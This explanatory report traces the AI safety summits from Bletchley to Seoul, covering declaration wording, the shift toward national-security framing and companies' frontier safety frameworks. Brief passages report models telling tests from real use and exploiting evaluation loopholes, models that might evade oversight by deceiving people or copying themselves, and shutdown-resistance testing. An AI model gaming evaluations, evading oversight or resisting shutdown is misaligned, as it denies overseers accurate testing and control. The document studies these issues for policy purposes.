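# International AI safety summits and the move from safety to national security, 2023 to 2026

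## What summit declarations are, and how AI safety differs from national security

Governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and another is due to take place in Geneva in June 2027. The summits usually produce a declaration, a short text in which governments set out their views on AI and what they intend to do about it. None of these declarations is legally binding. After the first summit, several governments also founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models, and linked them in a network. Since 2025, some of these bodies, including the British and American institutes, have dropped the word "safety" from their names, and national security and competition between states have taken up more of the agenda. This may be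 a change in vocabulary, in official remit or in the work itself, and distinguishing between these requires careful wording.

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means, roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Other efforts to govern AI were already under way. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had opened talks called the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and on 30 October, two days before the summit, its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced systems. President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October, as Privacy Laws & Business (2023) noted in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, and China announced its Global AI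 Governance Initiative the same month. Britain could have joined existing efforts, but its summit had a narrower subject, the dangers of the strongest models, and included countries outside the G7, among them China.

### How a declaration differs from a treaty

A treaty creates legal rights and duties between states. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four conditions: the parties intend to bind themselves, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the text, and the text is in writing. The title is not a condition, so a declaration can be a treaty. The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain and China concluded in 1984, is one, but the governments behind the 1992 Rio Declaration chose the word to signal that they were only stating aspirations. Whether a declaration is binding depends on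 what the parties intended, which can be hard to establish afterwards.

Lawyers therefore use wording to show whether a text is meant to bind. In *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, the US government told the International Law Commission (the UN body that studies and codifies international law) that it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. In older advice to negotiators, *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs also warned against using "undertake" in non-binding texts and suggested "should" or "intend to". Usage varies by country. The Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), in its *Guidance Note* on its own treaty practice, lists "will" as the non-binding counterpart of "shall", while the American office recommends avoiding "will" in non-binding texts because it leaves readers unsure.

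By these signs the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is plainly non-binding. It contains no "shall", no "agree" and no "undertake". (As chair, the UK government nevertheless called it "a landmark agreement", which is just the usage that American lawyers want other states to drop.)

The verbs in the Bletchley Declaration differ in strength. To "affirm" something is to state a belief. The governments affirmed that companies and others should design and use AI safely, which requires no further action from the governments themselves. To "encourage" is to express a wish about what others do. The governments encouraged "all relevant actors", especially companies, to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. "Resolve" is the strongest of the three because it states what the governments themselves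 intend to do, such as keep cooperating on frontier risks. But they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. This ranking is based on the ordinary meaning of the words and has no legal force, but governments do bargain over such differences. When states were drafting a political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, the US government, commenting on *Elements of a political declaration*, asked for "strengthen" or "promote" in place of "ensure", to avoid suggesting a legal requirement.

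*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives reasons that still apply for signing texts no court will enforce: informal agreements are quick, they avoid a political fight over ratification at home, states can revise or even renounce them, and the promises in them are less visible. States use them for serious matters too; Lipson's example is the Cuban missile crisis, which the two superpowers settled informally. Non-binding texts do avoid the ratification fight in the United States, where a president can join one without approval from Congress. The State Department must send Congress the texts of those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains, but only after the negotiators have finished. The next president can also abandon such a text without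 Congress's approval.

Governments have two further reasons to prefer non-binding texts for AI. Nobody in 2023 could say what the models of 2026 would be able to do, so governments had good reason not to commit to precise duties. Rival states can also endorse a loosely worded text together when they would be unlikely to ratify a detailed treaty. Non-binding texts are becoming more common across diplomacy as well. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) records that a large number of delegations raised this trend at the UN in 2024.

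A declaration can still matter without being binding. Human Rights Watch's *Written Submission* (2019) on the explosive-weapons text claims that political commitments shape what states do. The organisation was pressing for a declaration at the time, so it had reason to think highly of them, but the Office of Treaty Affairs had no such stake and also wrote that a non-binding text may carry "significant moral or political weight". Rarely, a declaration's provisions even become part of customary international law, as those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did. Usually, a declaration's weight depends on someone confronting the government with its promise, whether a journalist, another government or the host of the next summit.

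### Frontier AI and how people test it

The governments at Bletchley defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included narrow systems with dangerous abilities, which might include a program built only to design proteins. Because the standard for general-purpose models rises as they improve, a promise about "frontier AI" covers newer models without being redrafted. A model at the frontier in 2023 had fallen far behind it by 2026. The governments said they were worried partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

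This explains the interest in evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. To measure ability, testers set tasks of known difficulty, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and count how many the model completes. To study behaviour, they give the model an opportunity to misbehave and watch whether it refuses a dangerous request, still refuses when the user rephrases it, and stops when told to. In tests of dangerous abilities, a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a model that fails to write a working cyber-attack may still be able to write one if asked better.

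Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model to the public, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Doing so is harder after release, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then copy), it can no longer recall them. The outside body needs access to the unreleased model, and a non-binding declaration cannot compel a company to grant it. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed this testing with leading AI developers on the summit's second day. China had joined the declaration the day before but was not among those countries.

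### Safety, national security and competition

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI, whether it comes from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A national security framing presents AI risk mainly as a threat to the state from hostile actors. A competition framing presents AI mainly as a contest between states for a technical, economic or military lead.

An electricity grid can illustrate the differences between safety, national security and competition. If an operator lets an AI model make its switching decisions, and the model misreads a sensor and blacks out a city, that is a safety failure, which nobody intended. If a foreign intelligence service uses a model to break into the operator's computers and cause the same blackout, that is a national security matter. If a government rushes to add power stations so that its companies can train larger models than a rival country's,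 it is competing, and no blackout occurs.

In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy (2025), an American advocacy group, drew much the same line between safety and security. People speak of safety when a thing itself may be faulty, as with aircraft, and of security when they fear an attack. Writing in the week that Britain's institute changed its name, the center warned that attending only to misuse is like worrying about who is flying an aircraft while ignoring its condition. It also treated the pursuit of national power through technology as a separate trend. That seems right, though politicians often treat power and security as the same thing. A hostile group can do great harm with a model far less capable than the best, and a country can hold a comfortable lead while its own models endanger its citizens.

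Safety and security overlap a good deal. Safety as defined above includes misuse, so it already covers most of what worries a security ministry about AI. An institution that narrows its view to hostile actors leaves out accidents and, on a strict reading, cases where a model escapes control with no enemy involved.

The overlap is widest for the risk that a model helps a novice work toward a biological weapon. Suppose testers recruit two groups of people with no training in biology and let one use the model and the other only a search engine. Both groups must plan a difficult laboratory procedure, with a harmless substitute for the dangerous organism. If the group with the model does much better, testers say that the model provides "uplift". A safety official will ask what safeguards the developer should add before release, and will consider careless students as well as terrorists. A security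 official will ask which groups or states stand to gain, and may want to keep the finding secret. Someone concerned with competition may run the same test on a rival country's model to see how advanced it is, or may worry that safeguards will slow down their own country's product. They all use the same experiment, but differ in which models they test, who may read the report and what they do afterwards.

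An institute's new name proves little about its work. Biological testing is also a poor sign of a change in direction, because it is useful under every framing. Tests that don't assume a malicious actor, such as whether a model resists shutdown, are more informative. If an institute stopped running them, its work would have narrowed, whatever its name.

A government could not signal such a shift in Chinese by swapping one word for the other, because *anquan* means both safety and security, and the intended meaning depends on context. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that this often blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad with a much broader set of Chinese concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*,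 from the Chinese standards committee TC260, uses "safety" in its title but includes "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles. The translator Jeff Ding used both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The word "safety" in an English translation of a Chinese official text therefore reflects the translator's choice more than the policy, and the risks listed in the text are a better guide. Sheehan and Singer found that the second version of the framework, from September 2025, includes weapons misuse and loss of human control alongside Beijing's older concern with content.

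### Four questions for every declaration

Four questions apply to each declaration in the series: who signed it, what the signatories pledged to do, which frontier risks it names, and whether it mentions security or competition.

This report uses "signed" loosely. According to Department of Justice Canada's definitions, conferences commonly approve declarations, and states do not sign and ratify them. Britain printed a list of "countries represented" beneath the Bletchley text. The list still matters, and the countries missing from it can matter more than those on it. "Undertook" is also loose, since American negotiators avoid the word. Here it covers whatever governments said they would do themselves, as opposed to what they affirmed or asked of companies. An undertaking is worth more if it includes a date or names a body.

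The Bletchley text provides a baseline for comparing the risks named in later texts. It names misuse and loss of control, with special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Searching for the words "security" and "competition" can mislead, because "security" may mean only protecting a model from hackers, and "competition" may refer to companies in a market rather than one state's lead over another.

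## Bletchley Park, November 2023: what the declaration committed states to

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. They included both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), but not Russia. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, according to a UK government note.

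The British hosts wanted a mixed group at the summit. Rishi Sunak said at its close that a serious strategy for AI safety has to begin with all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

### How the governments described the risks

The declaration is about 1,300 words long, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). It starts with the good that AI could do in areas such as health, education and clean energy. The governments then acknowledge risks in daily life, where people already meet AI in housing, employment and justice, and recognise that issues including human rights, fairness, bias and privacy need attention. They call these issues critically important and urgent, but the agenda later in the declaration focuses on frontier risk.

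The governments defined the frontier without a numerical threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a test score, and named nobody to decide whether a particular model counts. A developer could argue, without contradicting the text, that its new model fell just short.

The governments attributed the dangers of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a model does what the people who build and use it want. The first summit text, which China and the United States both endorsed, therefore included loss of control. Whether later texts mention it is a useful sign of how far agendas have moved.

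The declaration's strongest sentence, which follows the one singling out cybersecurity and biotechnology, is about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments gave no probability or date, and a government could endorse the sentence without thinking the harm likely. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reads the text as international consensus that frontier systems carry significant risks and could do catastrophic harm if developers neglect safety. That seems fair, as long as "consensus" means only that no government objected strongly enough to keep its name off the declaration.

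The declaration uses the word "security" only in "food security" and "cybersecurity", and it does not mention military uses of AI or rivalry between states. Yet a defence ministry listing its own worries about AI would probably have begun with the same two fields, hacking and biology. They were also the examples at the summit's first roundtable, on misuse, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). Much of what officials later called AI security was therefore already being discussed in 2023 as safety.

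### What they said they would do

James and Suleiman (2023), in their Reuters report *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety*, called the agenda "two-pronged". First, the governments would identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and keep it current as models improve. Second, they would build "respective" risk-based policies, meaning that each country would set its own, with stricter rules where a system could do more harm, and could differ from the others according to its circumstances and laws. This policy work included more transparency from companies, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability".

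That phrase about public sector capability is the closest the declaration comes to mentioning national institutes, though a unit inside a ministry would fit it just as well. Britain had announced its AI Safety Institute the week before, and the White House announced an American one during the summit, but the governments at Bletchley did not ask each other to found such bodies.

The governments did resolve to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research". It was to include existing and new collaborations, whether between two countries or many, but the governments gave it no members, secretariat or budget. It is separate from the network that the institutes formed in 2024.

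Arranged from the firmest wording to the loosest, the main statements are these:

| Wording | What it covers | What leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| "we resolve" (four times) | Working together for safe AI; identifying, understanding and acting on frontier risks; supporting the research network; keeping up a global dialogue and continuing safety research | Governments act only "as appropriate" |
| "our agenda … will focus on" | Shared evidence and national policies | Collaboration on policy is "as appropriate", and approaches may differ |
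| "countries should consider" | Regulation that is proportionate and friendly to innovation | A country can consider it and decide otherwise |
| "we encourage" | Transparency from "all relevant actors" about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities | The transparency is "context-appropriate", and no one judges the context |
| "we affirm" | The "particularly strong responsibility" of frontier developers for safety, including through testing | No consequence follows if a developer neglects it |

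Ó hÉigeartaigh praised the clause on developers, and it rightly emphasizes their responsibility. But the companies were not parties to the declaration, so the clause states the responsibilities that governments think companies have to the public and gives no government a new way to enforce them.

Everything in the top row of the table is an activity to continue or support, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the commitment. A government could host a frontier company, test none of its models, pass no law, and still cite its attendance at the next meeting as evidence that it had kept its word. That meeting, which the governments looked forward to holding in 2024, is the only deadline of any kind. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The declaration sets no capability threshold at which anyone must stop or report, places no duty on companies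 that a court or regulator could apply, and provides for no inspections or penalties.

### The testing plan and the countries outside it

Ten countries and the EU took part in the second day's talks on testing: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, none of them Chinese. Eighteen of the countries that had endorsed the declaration do not appear in the UK government's published statement on the talks. Three of these, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, were represented through the EU. The other fifteen included China, India and every African and Latin American country at the summit.

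The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their own countries, and they planned to invest in the staff and methods this requires. They would plan to share results with other countries where the model was going to be released, if they could do so safely and securely. They also had in mind secondments, joint research and, in due course, shared standards. The text describes these steps as plans, and one list begins "the governments will plan to", so the planning itself was still to come.

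The joint statement and the chair's summary differ on how much the companies promised. The joint statement makes developers responsible for testing their own models and reducing the risks they find, but it contains nothing about giving an unreleased model to a government. In the chair's summary, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and that the companies would support independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models. This is a much stronger commitment, but the summary is the host's account of the meeting. A company that later withheld a model from a government would not have broken the joint statement issued in its name.

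The vocabulary also changed between the declaration and the testing statement, issued the next day. "National security" appears four times in the testing statement, which is the shorter text, each time ahead of safety in a list of risks. The governments also wrote of working with other governments that have "aligned interests". In its press release that day, the UK government announced a role for governments in testing "particularly for critical national security, safety and society harms".

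The most likely reason for the national security framing in the smaller meeting is that the governments there were mostly allies, who can discuss threats to the state more freely when China is not in the room. Another possible reason is that testers look for dangerous capabilities, and any discussion of those soon turns to weapons and hacking. Either way, officials were using this framing at the first summit, in the arrangement closest to practical work, more than a year before Britain's institute added "security" to its name.

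### What the hosts put off to later summits

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The chair's summary listed more ambitious policies that participants had raised and agreed to return to. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until proven safe and require it to pass through "gates" before release. This could apply to all current models or only to those above certain levels of capability.

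Participants also discussed testing models early in training, when a government could still influence how they turn out. Governments might limit how often a system may fail or surprise its operators, or require an infallible off-switch wherever AI runs critical infrastructure. Participants debated but did not agree on open-source models, which might pose particular safety risks but might also help outsiders do safety research. The remaining topics were election interference and the fair distribution of benefits.

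Several of these ideas would have filled a gap in the declaration. A mandatory check before release, for instance, needs a threshold, someone to test against it and some authority to block the release. But the hosts did not attribute the ideas to any named government, so it would be difficult to confront a particular minister in 2024 with what their country had favoured in 2023.

### Criticisms at the time, and the hosts' replies

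Many people, including some participants, thought the summit focused too much on extreme risks. The chair's summary records suggestions that wider societal harms might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and calls to tackle current harms with the same energy as those at the frontier. The hosts replied that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on present ones, as Sunak had said in a speech the week before. The summary also mentions other bodies already working on these questions, including the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights.

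This division of labour is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the summit had given present harms something comparable to the scientific report and testing plan it gave frontier AI. The other concerns received a paragraph of recognition, though Britain and its partners did announce £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the software security company AppOmni, also found the declaration narrow. He told SiliconANGLE that it did not cover attacks on current models, or on systems in which a model has access to tools and plugins. He argued that such systems could pose a significant risk even if the model itself could not do anything critically dangerous. Later events supported his objection. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that hackers, allegedly with Chinese state backing, used Claude Code in cyber-attacks in late 2025. Claude Code is a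 commercial coding assistant, and much of what makes it useful to a hacker is the tools it can operate.

Trade unions and campaign groups complained that civil society had too few seats. The hosts pointed to earlier conversations with a broader group, at events held by two learned academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), a research institute (the Alan Turing Institute) and the technology industry's trade association (techUK). That answer does little for people who wanted to hear from workers or people harmed by automated decisions. The hosts also said that civil society representatives were at the second day's discussions, but the testing statement from those discussions lists only governments and companies.

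The absence of binding rules drew only mild criticism. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported a wish for more specificity. Siân John, chief technology officer of the security consultancy NCC Group, told SiliconANGLE that she welcomed the promise of further summits but wanted clear and measurable targets. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called the declaration "an important first step". The chair's summary acknowledges that no single summit could resolve the challenges of frontier AI.

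The hosts' reply addresses a demand for a treaty, which was out of reach in two days, but not John's point, because a target can be measurable without being binding. The governments could have named a month by which each would publish its policy on frontier models, with no legal obligation to meet that date.

### The report on the science, as a test of the promise

The promise of shared evidence is the easiest part of the declaration to check because it led to a report. The UK government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that the countries at Bletchley would support an independent international report, which it tied to the declaration's commitment to a shared scientific understanding. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. In his closing speech, published by the UK government,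 Sunak said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea and that every country had committed to nominate experts.

The resemblance to the climate panel is limited. Governments approve that panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio's writers had full discretion over their text and the governments' nominees only advised. The writers could therefore publish conclusions that a government disliked. But no government has endorsed the findings, and a minister who finds them awkward can point that out.

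An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the final version would draw on further evidence from industry and civil society. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was the work of 96 experts and came out in January 2025. Thirty governments nominated members of its advisory panel: all 28 from the Bletchley list, as Sunak had said they would, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, nominated one member each. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce.

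The governments had also promised to sustain this understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which proved harder. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear this in mind. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued the first interim update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, with 30 countries still on the panel. They told Transformer's readers that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report.

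The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026 without the United States on its panel. The other countries listed in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are the same as the year before and include China. Readers could easily overlook the change because the report describes the nominees as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that passes 30 only with the UN, the EU and the OECD. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) has much the same wording. The abstract (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*) gives the exact number, 29 nations. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is not clear whether the government objected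 to the contents or was simply withdrawing from international agreements.

The practical loss was small, since a nominee had no veto and the American companies stayed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI, which is not on the 2025 list of reviewers, joined for 2026. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, is not on the later list. The loss of political support was considerable, because the evidence was meant to be shared by governments and the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, no longer formally supported it.

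The report also became narrower. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. It cited the declaration's distinction between frontier risks and broader ones. As a result, malicious use became more prominent, accounting for four of the eight chapters on particular risks in 2026, compared with four of 13 in 2025.

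The report kept separate chapters on loss of control and ordinary unreliability, neither of which requires a hostile actor, so this was not a turn to national security. It also kept "safety" in its title, even though the British officials who staff its secretariat alongside Mila, a research institute in Quebec, now work for an AI Security Institute. The topics it dropped were mostly everyday harms that critics had wanted the first summit to take more seriously.

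Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous capability before release. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Pre-deployment testing, the most practical idea from Bletchley in November 2023, had become harder to do reliably just as companies were basing decisions on it.

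The UN has taken up the broader concerns. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the first findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published the findings on 1 July 2026, days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. They cover the economy, human rights, information and child safety as well as security. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, stressed that the science came from every region and was available to every government.

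Both groups of scientists say that policymakers need good evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

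## Seoul, May 2024: a second declaration and commitments by companies

South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments and companies there both took up the idea of deciding in advance which test results will trigger which response, as one way to avoid acting too late. On the first day, leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a Statement of Intent on AI safety science. Ministers issued a longer statement on the second day, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. None of these four texts is legally binding. The three government texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the policy database AGORA has a copy of the company commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

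| Text | Who signed | What they said they would do | Frontier risks named | Security or competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support safety institutes and strive to cooperate on research | None | Only "secure", as in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| Statement of Intent | The same leaders | Coordinate safety research and develop a network | None | "Research security" only |
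| Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | Chemical and biological weapons; evading human oversight | "Safety and security" four times; no mention of state rivalry |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds | None; each company chooses | Protection of systems and model weights |

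### Who signed, and where China was

The leaders' session brought together the same ten countries that had discussed testing with companies on the second day at Bletchley. China took part in neither discussion. Its absence made it easier for the leaders to call for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", wording that Chinese negotiators would probably have resisted.

The ministers' list of signatories is much closer to the Bletchley one. It adds Mexico and New Zealand but lacks Brazil, Ireland and China. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, and China joined the ministers' discussions on safety. The press release leaves China off its list of signatories without giving a reason, and the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance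 of frontier AI* confirms that China was not among the 27 signatories.

China endorsed none of the three government texts, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The company Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory to any Seoul text in May 2024.

### Three goals instead of one

The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", but its successor was called the "AI Seoul Summit", and the leaders at Seoul looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. The summits had dropped "safety" from their name well before any institute did. The programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gave the leaders' session the subtitle "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", and the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals.

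On innovation, the ministers wanted low-power chips, retraining for workers, and easier access to AI resources for small firms, start-ups and universities. On inclusivity, they wanted AI education, joint research with developing countries and a fairer share of the benefits. These aims partly answered critics who had found Bletchley too narrow, but offered little to people worried about automated decisions in housing or employment.

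The new goals largely pushed safety out of the leaders' declaration. It contains one paragraph on safety institutes and a sentence on the responsibility of frontier developers, but does not describe what a frontier model might do. In the ministers' statement, safety still comes first and takes up six numbered paragraphs, compared with four for innovation and three for inclusivity.

The ministers were also more precise than the governments at Bletchley. The Bletchley declaration referred to "unintended issues of control", while the ministers described models that might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. On weapons, they were concerned about help to "non-state actors", which covers terrorist groups but not states' weapons programmes. Their list of severe risks omits cybersecurity and disinformation, two of Bletchley's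 special concerns. "Severe" has replaced "catastrophic", which appears in none of the four texts.

The repeated phrase "safety and security" shows that security language was becoming more common nine months before Britain's institute changed its name. It had not yet narrowed the agenda, since the ministers treated loss of control, which requires no hostile actor, as seriously as weapons. They wrote about innovation in terms of growth in every country's economy and did not mention one state staying ahead of another.

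The ministers' main undertaking had a deadline, unlike Bletchley's. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit in February 2025. The British press release described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the statement did not oblige ministers to produce a proposal by then. The ministers also limited their own role in managing risk to models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes any system a government builds for its own use.

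The Statement of Intent is weaker still. The leaders listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. It still led the safety institutes to form their network later that year.

### What the companies promised

The companies' written commitments went further than the governments'. The companies promised to develop frontier AI responsibly, using the verb "undertake", which American treaty lawyers advise against in non-binding texts. They also promised to show how they had done so by publishing a safety framework before the French summit.

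There was already reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release. It cited a Politico report that three of them had still not given Britain's institute that access by late April 2024.

In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they take adequate precautions. They should explain how they chose each threshold, give examples of situations they would find intolerable, and monitor how close their models are to the thresholds. It must also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

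Next, the company describes the precautions that would keep risk below the threshold, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft. It also says what it will do if a model's risk reaches the threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no precaution can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

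That is the strongest promise in any of the Seoul texts, but it depends entirely on the company's own judgements. Other paragraphs require the company to assign staff and resources, and to be open with the public unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. It should share the more sensitive details with its home government, again "as appropriate".

### From a test result to a response

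OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), shows how a threshold is supposed to work. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful additional help that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

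Suppose OpenAI tests a new model for uplift and finds that novices using it get much further than novices with only tools from 2021. OpenAI's staff put the results in one report and the planned safeguards in another. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

At the High level, OpenAI must have security controls against theft during development, and before releasing a model it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, "Critical", a model could help an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat, or carry out the whole process without human help. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model.

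The 2021 baseline is sensible. If OpenAI compared each model with the best one already on sale, every new release might seem to add little danger while the total kept rising. But "meaningful" has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI runs the tests and judges the safeguards itself. Its leaders can also decide without the advisory group, although the board can reverse their decision.

Anthropic's similar threshold covers significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The company explained it less fully than the Seoul text calls for. Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations.

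Some companies also set an earlier threshold as a warning. In March 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyber-attacks (Tech Policy Press, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). The ministers in Seoul had not included cyber-attacks in their list of risks.

### How many companies kept their word

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, bringing the total to 20. They were Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

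*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded 11 published frameworks in March 2025, just after the deadline. xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia later published the twelfth. METR still lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

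Ten of the original 16 companies published, as did two of the four latecomers. None of the three Chinese signatories did, and Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline set by a summit in Paris. The record was better among the companies building the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published, but two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither signed nor published anything.

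In December 2025 METR found that nine of the 12 published frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies included all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this measure, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the core of the Seoul promise in writing.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded the same 12 frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion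 would have scored 51%.

Companies scored lowest on the promises at the centre of the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Their precautions against loss of control were often descriptions of future research. Most companies hedged major decisions, such as a pause, with "may consider" or "as appropriate". Governments had also used "as appropriate" to qualify their promises at Bletchley.

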